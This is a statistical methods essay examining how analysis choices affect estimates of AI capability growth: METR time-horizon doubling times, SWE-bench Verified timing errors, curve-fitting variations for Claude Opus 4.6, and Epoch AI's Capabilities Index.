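| AI model | Release date | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Record on METR's tasks? | Record on SWE-bench Verified? |
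|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 Nov 2023 | 8.56 | 1.18 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 Mar 2024 | 6.42 | 0.83 | no | no |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.17 | 5.96 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 20 Jun 2024 | 18.22 | 5.91 | yes | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 Oct 2024 | 28.98 | 16.88 | yes | yes |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 39.21 | 51.21 | yes | yes |

The dates come from *AI Doubling Rate*. The first can be checked against *OpenAI DevDay* (Crouse, 2023), which gives 6 November 2023 as the date of the developer conference where OpenAI announced the model, which it also calls GPT-4 Turbo. The first model in the table counts as a record because nothing in the table came before it.

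There are three decisions with two options each:

- the tasks: METR's own or SWE-bench Verified
- the AI models: all six, or only those that set a record on the tasks in question
- the start of the trend: November 2023 or the beginning of 2024

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The later start removes only GPT-4 1106, the one AI model in the table released before 2024. By the standard of the previous section, the eight specifications shouldn't share a table, because records and all releases are different estimands. They are together here to show the effect of each choice.

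For each specification, let *t* be the release date in days and *y* the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. The slope of the least-squares line is

*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. For all six AI models on SWE-bench Verified, *b* comes to 0.01435 doublings per day, and 1/0.01435 is about 70 days. This agrees with the published figure, so the dates and the method are probably close to METR's. The other seven go the same way. The doubling times below are this report's own arithmetic from the published horizons, sorted from fastest to slowest.

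| Tasks | AI models | Start | Number of AI models | Doubling time (days) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | all | 2024 | 5 | 54 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | all | Nov 2023 | 6 | 70 | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | records | 2024 | 3 | 74 | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | records | Nov 2023 | 4 | 79 | 2.6 |
| METR's | all | 2024 | 5 | 107 | 3.5 |
| METR's | records | 2024 | 4 | 113 | 3.7 |
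| METR's | all | Nov 2023 | 6 | 155 | 5.1 |
| METR's | records | Nov 2023 | 5 | 174 | 5.7 |

The slowest estimate is more than three times the fastest, although all eight come from the same six AI models over the same 13 months.

### What drives the spread

The choice of tasks matters most. All four doubling times estimated from SWE-bench Verified are shorter than all four estimated from METR's tasks, so the marks for the two options would not overlap on a specification curve. An analysis of variance on the logarithms of the doubling times attributes 78% of the spread to the tasks, 13% to the start date and 4% to the record rule. Interactions between these choices account for the remaining 4% or so.

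The doubling times differ because the horizon grew 4.6-fold on METR's tasks between GPT-4 1106 and o1, but 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues reported doubling times of 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's tasks, but they used a different set of AI models for each. With the same six models for both, the doubling times are 70 and 155 days, so the gap is slightly wider.

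Starting the trend in 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third on METR's tasks and by 6% or 22% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4 1106 did better than Claude 3 Opus on both, though it came out four months earlier. Including it therefore raises the early end of the fitted line, and leaving it out makes the trend steeper.

The record rule has the smallest effect overall, but it selects different AI models on each set of tasks. On METR's tasks it removes only Claude 3 Opus. On SWE-bench Verified it also removes the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose horizon of 5.91 minutes was three seconds shorter than GPT-4o's 5.96. The METR author quoted above thinks it makes little sense to care whether an AI model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it, given how imprecise horizons are. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had just beaten GPT-4o, the 74 days would only have dropped to 70, and the 79 would have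 stayed the same.

A choice that isn't on the list makes a much bigger difference. To count as a record in the 2024 specifications, a new AI model could have to beat every earlier model, or only those released since January. The table uses the first rule, so GPT-4 1106 still keeps Claude 3 Opus from being a record, even though GPT-4 1106 is no longer in the fit. Under the second rule, Claude 3 Opus is automatically a record because it is the first release of the year, and the 74 days on SWE-bench Verified become 54. On METR's tasks, all five AI models become records, so the "records" and "all" rows are the same analysis and one of them has to be dropped. I would defend the first rule, since a model that was worse than one already on sale didn't set a record in any useful sense. But someone could easily write code that applies the second rule without noticing.

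None of the eight estimates is precise. With all six AI models included, a standard 95% interval runs from 45 to 151 days on SWE-bench Verified and from 92 to 493 days on METR's tasks. The estimate from only three AI models is too imprecise to rule out shrinking horizons. In the terms of Del Giudice and Gangestad, the rows also differ in precision, and a fit to three points should count less than a fit to six.

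The two intervals overlap, but the same AI models were tested on both sets of tasks, so the difference between the sets is better established than the overlap suggests. If we divide each model's horizon on METR's tasks by its horizon on SWE-bench Verified and fit a line to the logarithm of this ratio, the line slopes downward, with a p-value of about 0.02. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance, though it could still be due to measurement error.

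### Should SWE-bench Verified stay in?

Kwa and colleagues think measurement error is at least part of the explanation. Nobody systematically timed people on SWE-bench Verified. Instead, annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. METR converted each range to a single number by taking the geometric mean of its endpoints.

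To check the numbers, METR had its own contractors attempt six of the issues. Two were in the one-to-four-hour range, which METR had converted to 120 minutes. The contractors averaged 132 minutes on these, close to METR's figure. The other four were in the under-15-minute range, which METR had converted to 3.9 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33.

So the easy issues took the contractors about eight times as long as METR had assumed, while the harder ones took hardly any longer than assumed. A weak AI model solves mainly easy issues, so its horizon comes out far too short. A strong model's horizon depends on the harder issues, for which METR's assumed times are roughly correct. The trend line therefore starts too low and ends in about the right place, which makes it too steep. The published horizons fit this explanation quite well. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon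 almost eight times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's is slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

METR's conversion adds to the problem. The lowest range has no stated lower end, and its geometric mean of 3.9 minutes implies that METR used one minute. A lower end of five minutes would have given a mean of 8.7 minutes. No issue in the dataset has a length below 3.9 minutes, so the horizons of 0.83 and 1.18 minutes for the two weakest AI models depend on extending the fitted curve to tasks several times shorter than any in it.

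How much of the gap could the timing error explain? A rough way to find out is to assume that annotated times and contractor times are related by a power law that passes through the two averages METR measured:

contractor time = 33 × (annotated time / 3.9)^0.40

A doubling of the annotated time then corresponds to only 0.40 doublings of the contractor time, so the trend slows in proportion. The doubling time rises from 70 days to about 172, a little longer than the 155 days on METR's own tasks. On this assumption, the timing error explains the whole gap.

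This estimate of the doubling time isn't usable because it relies on four easy issues whose times differ by a factor of ten. If easy issues take contractors half as long as those four suggest, the estimate becomes 115 days, and if they take twice as long, it becomes about 345. But the exercise shows that the most influential choice in the table might reflect only how someone guessed the length of small bug fixes.

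I think a multiverse about horizons in contractor time should exclude the SWE-bench Verified rows, because the two sets of tasks are not equivalent. The annotated times are a worse measure of contractor time, and METR knows the direction of their error. It learned this by timing people, so the reason for excluding the rows doesn't depend on the result.

There is a case for keeping SWE-bench Verified's annotated times somewhere. They at least attempt to measure how long an engineer who knows the code would take. Such an engineer is a sensible comparison for an AI model, and for some purposes a better one than a contractor who has never seen the code. On METR's internal issues, the engineers who knew the code were many times faster than contractors. A multiverse that contains only METR's tasks also can't show whether those tasks are unusual. When METR compared several benchmarks in 2025, it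 found doubling times of two to six months across software, mathematics and science questions, so SWE-bench Verified's 70 days is at the fast end but not absurd. SWE-bench Verified could have a separate multiverse, with the one-minute lower end as one of the choices to vary. Kwa and colleagues did something similar when they reported it as an outside check and left it out of their main trend.

Extending that separate multiverse to newer AI models would be a mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least 59% of the audited problems had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or problem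 descriptions from memory, so they had seen them in training. Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and nobody knows the net effect on each AI model's score. OpenAI no longer reports results on the benchmark. It didn't test the six AI models in the table for memorised answers, so its memorisation finding is only weak evidence about 2024.

Excluding SWE-bench Verified and separating the two estimands leaves two pairs of the eight specifications. The record doubled every 113 or 174 days, and the horizon across all six AI models doubled every 107 or 155 days. Each pair differs only in whether the fit includes GPT-4 1106. When METR measured that model again in January 2026, with more tasks and new software, its horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes. Using the new value shortens the 155 days to 112, close to the 107 without the model. It also makes Claude 3 Opus a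 record, so the two estimands give the same answer. This comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o's horizon also fell in the new measurements, but the table still has its old value. Even so, most of the remaining disagreement between the specifications seems to come from METR's first estimate for GPT-4 1106.

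## Measuring each AI model: variations on the time horizon

METR used the same formula to calculate its old and new horizons for GPT-4 1106. In 2026, METR and two statisticians at Berkeley instead kept the tasks the same and varied the formula. METR focused its checks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon on the chart at the time.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

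Kwa and colleagues assume that an AI model's chance of success depends only on how long a task takes people. For a task of *m* minutes, the chance is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*m*/*h*)^β)

This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of *m*. When *m* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for *m* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

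*m*ₚ = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). For example, an AI model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 has a predicted success rate of 80% on 24-minute tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks.

The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement from the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. Thomas Kwa points out in a January 2026 note for METR that an AI model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at long tasks, because those successes flatten the whole curve. If every AI model's curve had the same slope, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both would double at the same rate. The close match between the published doubling times (204 and 207 days) is therefore weaker support for the trend than it appears. Jonas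 Moss, in a Bayesian reanalysis, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task has a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR fits these values separately for each AI model, so a new release doesn't change the horizons of older models.

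A model with a 50% success rate may get mixed results on each task, or it may consistently succeed on some tasks and fail on others. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts on the rest.

### The penalty on steep curves

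On 20 March 2026, Alexander Barry published a research note for METR on how much the time horizons depend on choices in this fit. METR had just corrected its mistaken penalty on steep curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

The penalty flattened each AI model's curve by turning it about the middle of the data, which had opposite effects on strong and weak AI models. A strong AI model succeeds at most of the tasks, so the middle of its data lies at tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak AI model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake also made most 80% horizons too short.

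AI models' occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial also flatten the curves. The logistic formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and a failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success adds as much to the loss as ten failures where it predicted 50%, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The fitting procedure reduces the loss by choosing a shallower curve, which raises the 50% horizon of a strong AI model.

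Barry showed this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. That made Claude Opus 4.6's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. No other AI model's 50% horizon dropped much. Opus 4.6 was the closest to the end of the task suite, so it had few results on harder tasks to constrain the curve.

### Eleven other curves

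Barry then tried eleven alternatives. One gave all AI models the same slope. Two capped the success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would affect the fit less. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches its limits more slowly, or with a survival curve, which treats failure like a death. Others fitted the same shapes by least squares. The most flexible alternatives used no formula for the curve; one took a rolling average of success over tasks of similar length.

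For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35% for recent AI models, and raised the 80% horizon.

Barry also used cross-validation to compare how well the curves predict data they weren't fitted to. For each AI model, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curve on the others and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope did best on both of the scores Barry used, so estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information. The survival curve and most of the other logistic fits were close behind.

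This is a good reason to prefer the shared slope, but a curve can predict success well overall without being the most accurate where it crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026 with twelve different scores. The shared slope did better on eleven and worse on the other, which measures the 50% horizon directly and counts every task equally.

### Five public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, so an AI model could have seen them in training. Using only the private tasks typically changes 50% horizons by 5–10%, in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, this cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

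Barry traced nearly all of this to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that count as eight hours each. The suite included five of them, all public. On one, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%.

Cheating seems unlikely. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the AI model had memorised them. The RE-Bench problems involve optimising code, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. Barry's explanation is that there are so few long tasks that a handful can move the result this much. If so, the private-only horizon is an estimate from a somewhat different mix of tasks, with fewer of the kind that suits this AI model, rather than a correction of the 12-hour figure.

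### Errors in the human times

The formula treats each task's human time as exactly known. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but few of the longest tasks have any timed attempts. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, people had successfully timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

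Even if errors in the recorded task times average out to zero, they can bias the horizons. The longest recorded times are more likely to be too high, just as the top scorers in an exam were probably a bit lucky. AI models with horizons near the suite's longest tasks then get credit for longer tasks than they completed.

A crude remedy is to cap all task lengths at eight hours, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%, though some stay above eight hours. Barry takes this as a sign that the long horizons don't result from badly overestimating the lengths of long tasks. This evidence is not very strong, because when no task is longer than eight hours, any horizon above eight hours is an extrapolation beyond the data.

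Barry's other method was simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX). Nobody can remove the errors from the times, but an analyst can add more and watch what happens:

1. Estimate how much error the human times already contain.
2. Add random error of λ times that variance, refit the curve, and repeat with 200 random datasets for each value of λ.
3. Fit the relationship between the added error and the horizon, in the form *h*(λ) = *h*·e^(*c*λ).
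4. Set λ to −1, which stands for taking away the error that was there from the start. The corrected horizon is *h*·e^(−*c*).

For Claude Opus 4.6 and the standard curve, the correction is −36%, so *c* is about 0.45. Doubling the error variance would therefore raise the horizon by about 57% on average, but across simulated datasets the 95% range ran from no change to a rise of 150%. Step 4 also extends the relationship into a region with no data. Barry puts the likely reduction for the standard curve at 25–40% and warns against relying on the exact numbers.

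The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon of any AI model before Claude Opus 4.5.

### Sixteen horizons for Claude Opus 4.6

Barry combined the noise correction with several curves and both sets of tasks, which is close to a small multiverse for a single AI model. The table gives the 50% horizon in hours. Barry published the corrected values and the two uncorrected values for the standard curve. The other six uncorrected values follow from the percentage changes in the note.

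| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (standard) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Survival curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The published estimate of 12 hours is the highest of the sixteen, and their median is 7.1 hours. On private tasks with the noise correction, all four estimates are between 5.2 and 5.6 hours, so the choice of curve hardly matters.

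In an analysis of variance on the logarithms, the set of tasks accounts for about half the spread, the noise correction for a third and the choice of curve for only 3%. Most of the remainder comes from interactions between choices. When all tasks are included, the noise correction lowers the estimate by only 6% with the shared-slope curve, but by 36–39% with the other three curves.

Because of that overlap, checking one choice at a time would greatly overstate the combined effect. The shared slope alone lowers the 12-hour estimate by 30%, the private tasks by 40% and the noise correction by 36%. If these effects were independent, making all three changes would leave 3.2 hours, but the actual result is 5.6 hours. All three probably remove some of the same problem, which is that a shallow curve near the end of the suite can cross 50% almost anywhere.

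The table leaves out defensible choices that would raise the horizon, such as counting failed human attempts or using arithmetic means for the human times, so it doesn't show that the true horizon is well below 12 hours. The options in the table also aren't all equivalent. The noise correction is what Del Giudice and Gangestad call an uncertain choice, so its two versions belong in separate multiverses.

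The ordinary statistical uncertainty is larger than any of these differences. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. All sixteen estimates are inside that interval or within ten minutes of its lower end. Cotra, who works at METR, also reports that of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the AI model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. These counts don't depend on any curve.

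The interval is so wide mainly because it allows for a different draw of tasks. For most AI models, that alone creates uncertainty of about a factor of two in either direction. Barry considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis choices. The table supports this, since removing 34 of the 228 tasks changed the estimates more than any change of curve did.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

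METR also assumes in all its published horizons that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Under this assumption, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks increases the difficulty for an AI model as much as going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Starting from the shared-slope fit, they replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. In terms of the odds of success, their fit is

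log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log₂ *m*)

where α is the AI model's ability and the function *f* converts human time to difficulty. The fit requires only that *f* never decrease. Barry had tried splines without much success, but with a separate one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian used one *f* for all 26, so every AI model's results help to determine its shape.

Their second fit uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together. It gives every task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than its human time suggests, and lets these deviations be correlated among tasks from the same family. It also accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts at a task. If attempts were independent, all of an AI model's attempts at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In the data, this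 happens 83% of the time, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks.

The estimated *f* is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI models.

To compare the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks, for twelve comparisons in total. Both new fits scored better than the shared-slope logistic in all twelve. The gain comes largely from six AI models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the evidence is too weak to show an improvement, and for the strongest ones the curves are nearly identical.

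Because of the flat stretch, steady growth in ability could look like a spurt in the middle of METR's chart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time, but by only a quarter of a unit per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. If an AI developer's models gained one unit of ability every six months, their time horizon would double every six months until it reached 2 minutes. It would then rise to 30 minutes, almost four doublings, in the next six months, before returning to the old pace.

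METR's published chart shows less of this than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian found that the abilities from their item-response fit, plotted on a suitable scale, almost exactly match METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The time horizons they estimated themselves match less well, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Because METR's formula forces a straight line through the flat stretch, it seems to produce a good measure of ability labelled in minutes, though the labels between 2 and 30 minutes are doubtful.

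So the general rise doesn't depend on the straight-line assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Doubling times estimated over short periods are more sensitive to the assumption. Most of the 2024 AI models in the previous section's example had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, so using the spline could give a noticeably different pace for that year.

A weakness of the analysis is that it takes the human times as given. If contractors needed a few minutes to orient themselves on every short task, the recorded times would understate the differences between those tasks and distort the shape of *f*. The shape beyond 30 hours is also unknown, since the suite had no tasks longer than that. Beyond that point, *f* could flatten again or get steeper, which matters for the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. Their update has its own robustness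 checks and time-horizon diagnostics.

### Level and slope

Many of these variations change the horizons a lot but barely affect the doubling time. Switching to arithmetic means, for example, would multiply every horizon by roughly the same factor, which would change the level of the trend line but barely change its slope. The level still affects forecasts because it shifts the date when the trend reaches any given horizon. Halving all the horizons delays that date by one doubling time. If the horizons were all ten times too long, correcting them would delay it by 3.3 doubling times, or about 23 months at one doubling every 207 days.

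Some of the error in METR's data shifts all the time horizons together, so it affects the trend's slope less than its level. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI models, and a suite that happened to contain easy ones would raise every horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. In their 2025 sensitivity analysis, changing the regularization or task weights barely affected the trend. ErnestScribbler found that timing faster or slower people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changed the doubling time.

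An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Long tasks would then look too short, and progress too slow. The effect on the long-run trend should be modest, as Kwa argues, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were measured at half their true length, with the error growing steadily from the shortest tasks up, the true range would be 14 doublings and the doubling time would drop from 207 days to about 193. But Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, points out that most of the long tasks have no measured times. An error confined to those tasks would affect almost only the newest AI models and could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

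Most of Barry's variations also affect the newest AI models most. The 40% cut from using private tasks removes

log₂(0.6) = −0.74

doublings from Claude Opus 4.6 and almost nothing from the others, which bends the end of the trend downwards. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. A rise from 5 hours to 12 in that time means a doubling every two months. A rise from 5 hours to 7.2 means one roughly every five months.

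This affects a fitted trend more when the series is short, as it is in claims about the latest pace. For twelve AI models released at even intervals over three years, with horizons that double every 131 days, cutting the last horizon by 40% lengthens the fitted doubling time to 136 days. For four AI models released over one year, with a doubling time of 89 days, the same cut lengthens it to 106 days.

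METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite steepened the trend since 2023, because it lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time calculated from GPT-4 1106 and GPT-5 alone fell from 5.2 months to 3.6. The fitted doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR used fewer AI models for the second figure. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not remeasured GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons.

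Some of the movement came from METR's switch to new software for running the attempts. On the same 170 tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164, though the second change could easily be due to chance. METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to random variation between attempts. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If so, the 165 and 131 days estimate slightly different quantities.

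## Choosing benchmarks and a common scale

METR tests AI models on the same set of tasks, but Epoch AI has no common set for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because developers and outside testers run each model on only some benchmarks. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations.

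Filling in the missing scores wouldn't help much, since GPT-2 would score zero on the hardest benchmarks and o3 would get almost everything right on the easiest. To compare the two, an analyst has to link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones through models tested on some of each. The linking method affects how fast AI seems to improve.

### From scores to capabilities

The ECI assumes that each AI model has a single capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

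score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

This is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4/α, or about 2.77/α, points of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. That increase takes about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

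Ho and colleagues estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes together, 255 numbers in all, by finding the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. They didn't use release dates, so the estimates don't rely on the assumption that newer AI models are better.

Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for every estimate and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. An AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information.

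### Fixing the units

The scores don't determine all 255 numbers. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves *C* − *D* unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope leaves α(*C* − *D*) unchanged. Neither change affects the predicted scores, so the analyst has to choose a zero and a unit by fixing some values, called the anchor, in advance.

Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the highest capability to date rose by 0.55 units a year from 2023 to late 2025 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI now anchors the scale to two AI models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models were 0.84 units apart on the old scale, so one old unit is about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points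 a year.

The figure of 13 is meaningful only relative to other rates on the same scale. The scale's anchors are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 413 days later, so the average pace between them is 17.7 points a year by definition. A different pair of anchors would multiply every growth rate by the same factor. Claims of acceleration depend on the ratio of two growth rates, which would stay the same.

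When Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks as the anchor, the scores barely changed. In principle they shouldn't change at all once converted to the same units, but the fit includes a small penalty on large values, whose effect depends on the units. The paper gives no growth rates for this test. For acceleration, different anchors are about as close to equivalent, in Del Giudice and Gangestad's sense, as the options for any choice in this field.

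Anchoring to two AI models makes it hard to compare progress across subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, each using only benchmarks from its own subject but the same two anchors. The anchors are set 20 points apart in both subjects, even if AI improved twice as fast at maths between them. Epoch AI warns that the indices can't show whether one subject has advanced faster than another in the long run. They can still show that a particular AI model is better at maths than its general score suggests.

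### Adding and removing benchmarks

Ho and colleagues varied several other choices in an appendix. They reported a new growth rate for only two of them.

| Variation | Growth of the record (units per year) | Effect on AI models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.67) | |
| Random subsets of benchmarks | 0.54 (0.43 to 0.64) | Not reported |
| Data from before 2023 added | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46) | 0.04 units or less for five well-known AI models |
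| Another benchmark as anchor | Not reported | Very small |
| Different minimum number of benchmarks per AI model | Not reported | Similar scores, with more outliers if the minimum is low |
| Benchmarks that laboratories report, compared with others | Not reported | 0.12 units higher on the reported ones |
| Straight line instead of S-curve | Not reported | Not reported, but fits about equally well |

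The third row shows that the growth rate can change substantially even when models' scores barely do. Adding the older data lowered the growth rate by 24%, but the scores of GPT-4, GPT-4.5, o1, o3 and GPT-5 hardly changed and their order stayed the same. Most of the drop comes from including a period of slower progress. The scale itself changed little, since the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by only about 6%, from 1.05 units to 0.99.

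Ho and colleagues dropped a random subset of the benchmarks, refitted everything and repeated this 100 times. In 95% of the draws, the growth rate stayed within about 20% of the median, so no single benchmark seems to drive the result. How reassuring this is depends on how many benchmarks they dropped each time, which they don't state.

Random subsets also can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a random half of it would lean the same way. A multiverse needs subsets that someone might choose for a reason, such as only multi-step tasks or tests whose questions have never been public.

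What counts as one benchmark is partly arbitrary too. The fit uses one average score per benchmark, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter as a single number. If its makers had split it into two benchmarks of 8,000 questions each, the same questions would have had twice the influence. Ho and colleagues would like to use results for individual questions, but these aren't available for many benchmarks.

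Laboratories also train with some benchmarks in mind. To test for this, Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly hard. AI models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a gap that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on the anchor.

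With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Publishing a score is also an imperfect proxy for training for the benchmark. But the possible bias in the growth rate looks limited. If the whole 0.12 units had built up over the three years of data, it would explain about 0.04 of the 0.55 units a year.

According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic runs the same method on its own selection of benchmarks, some of them internal. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, and outsiders can't leave out some of the benchmarks and repeat the calculation.

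New results also change old scores, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together. Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points in the December 2025 table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 153.06 by September 2026. The change is small on a scale that runs past 160, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 by almost a quarter, from 4.0 points to 3.1. An estimate of the pace of progress in late 2025 based on those two models would have changed noticeably. The new fitting method may account for part of the change in score.

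*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services at constant quality, uses a scale designed to be more stable. It takes GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the reference and links later generations of benchmarks to it in two stages. The anchors stay fixed when newer benchmarks are added, so a recent benchmark with few scores can't distort the link between older and newer AI models. However, any error in the anchors stays in the scale, so the paper's audit starts by testing them and also refits the scale with a new set.

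### One capability or four

A single number per model predicts scores on most benchmarks quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. An index with more coding benchmarks would therefore favour Anthropic, and one with more image benchmarks would favour Google.

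The choice of benchmarks can change which model holds the record because the leading scores are so close. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and the 90% interval for each was more than five points wide. Adding a few coding or image benchmarks could put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead.

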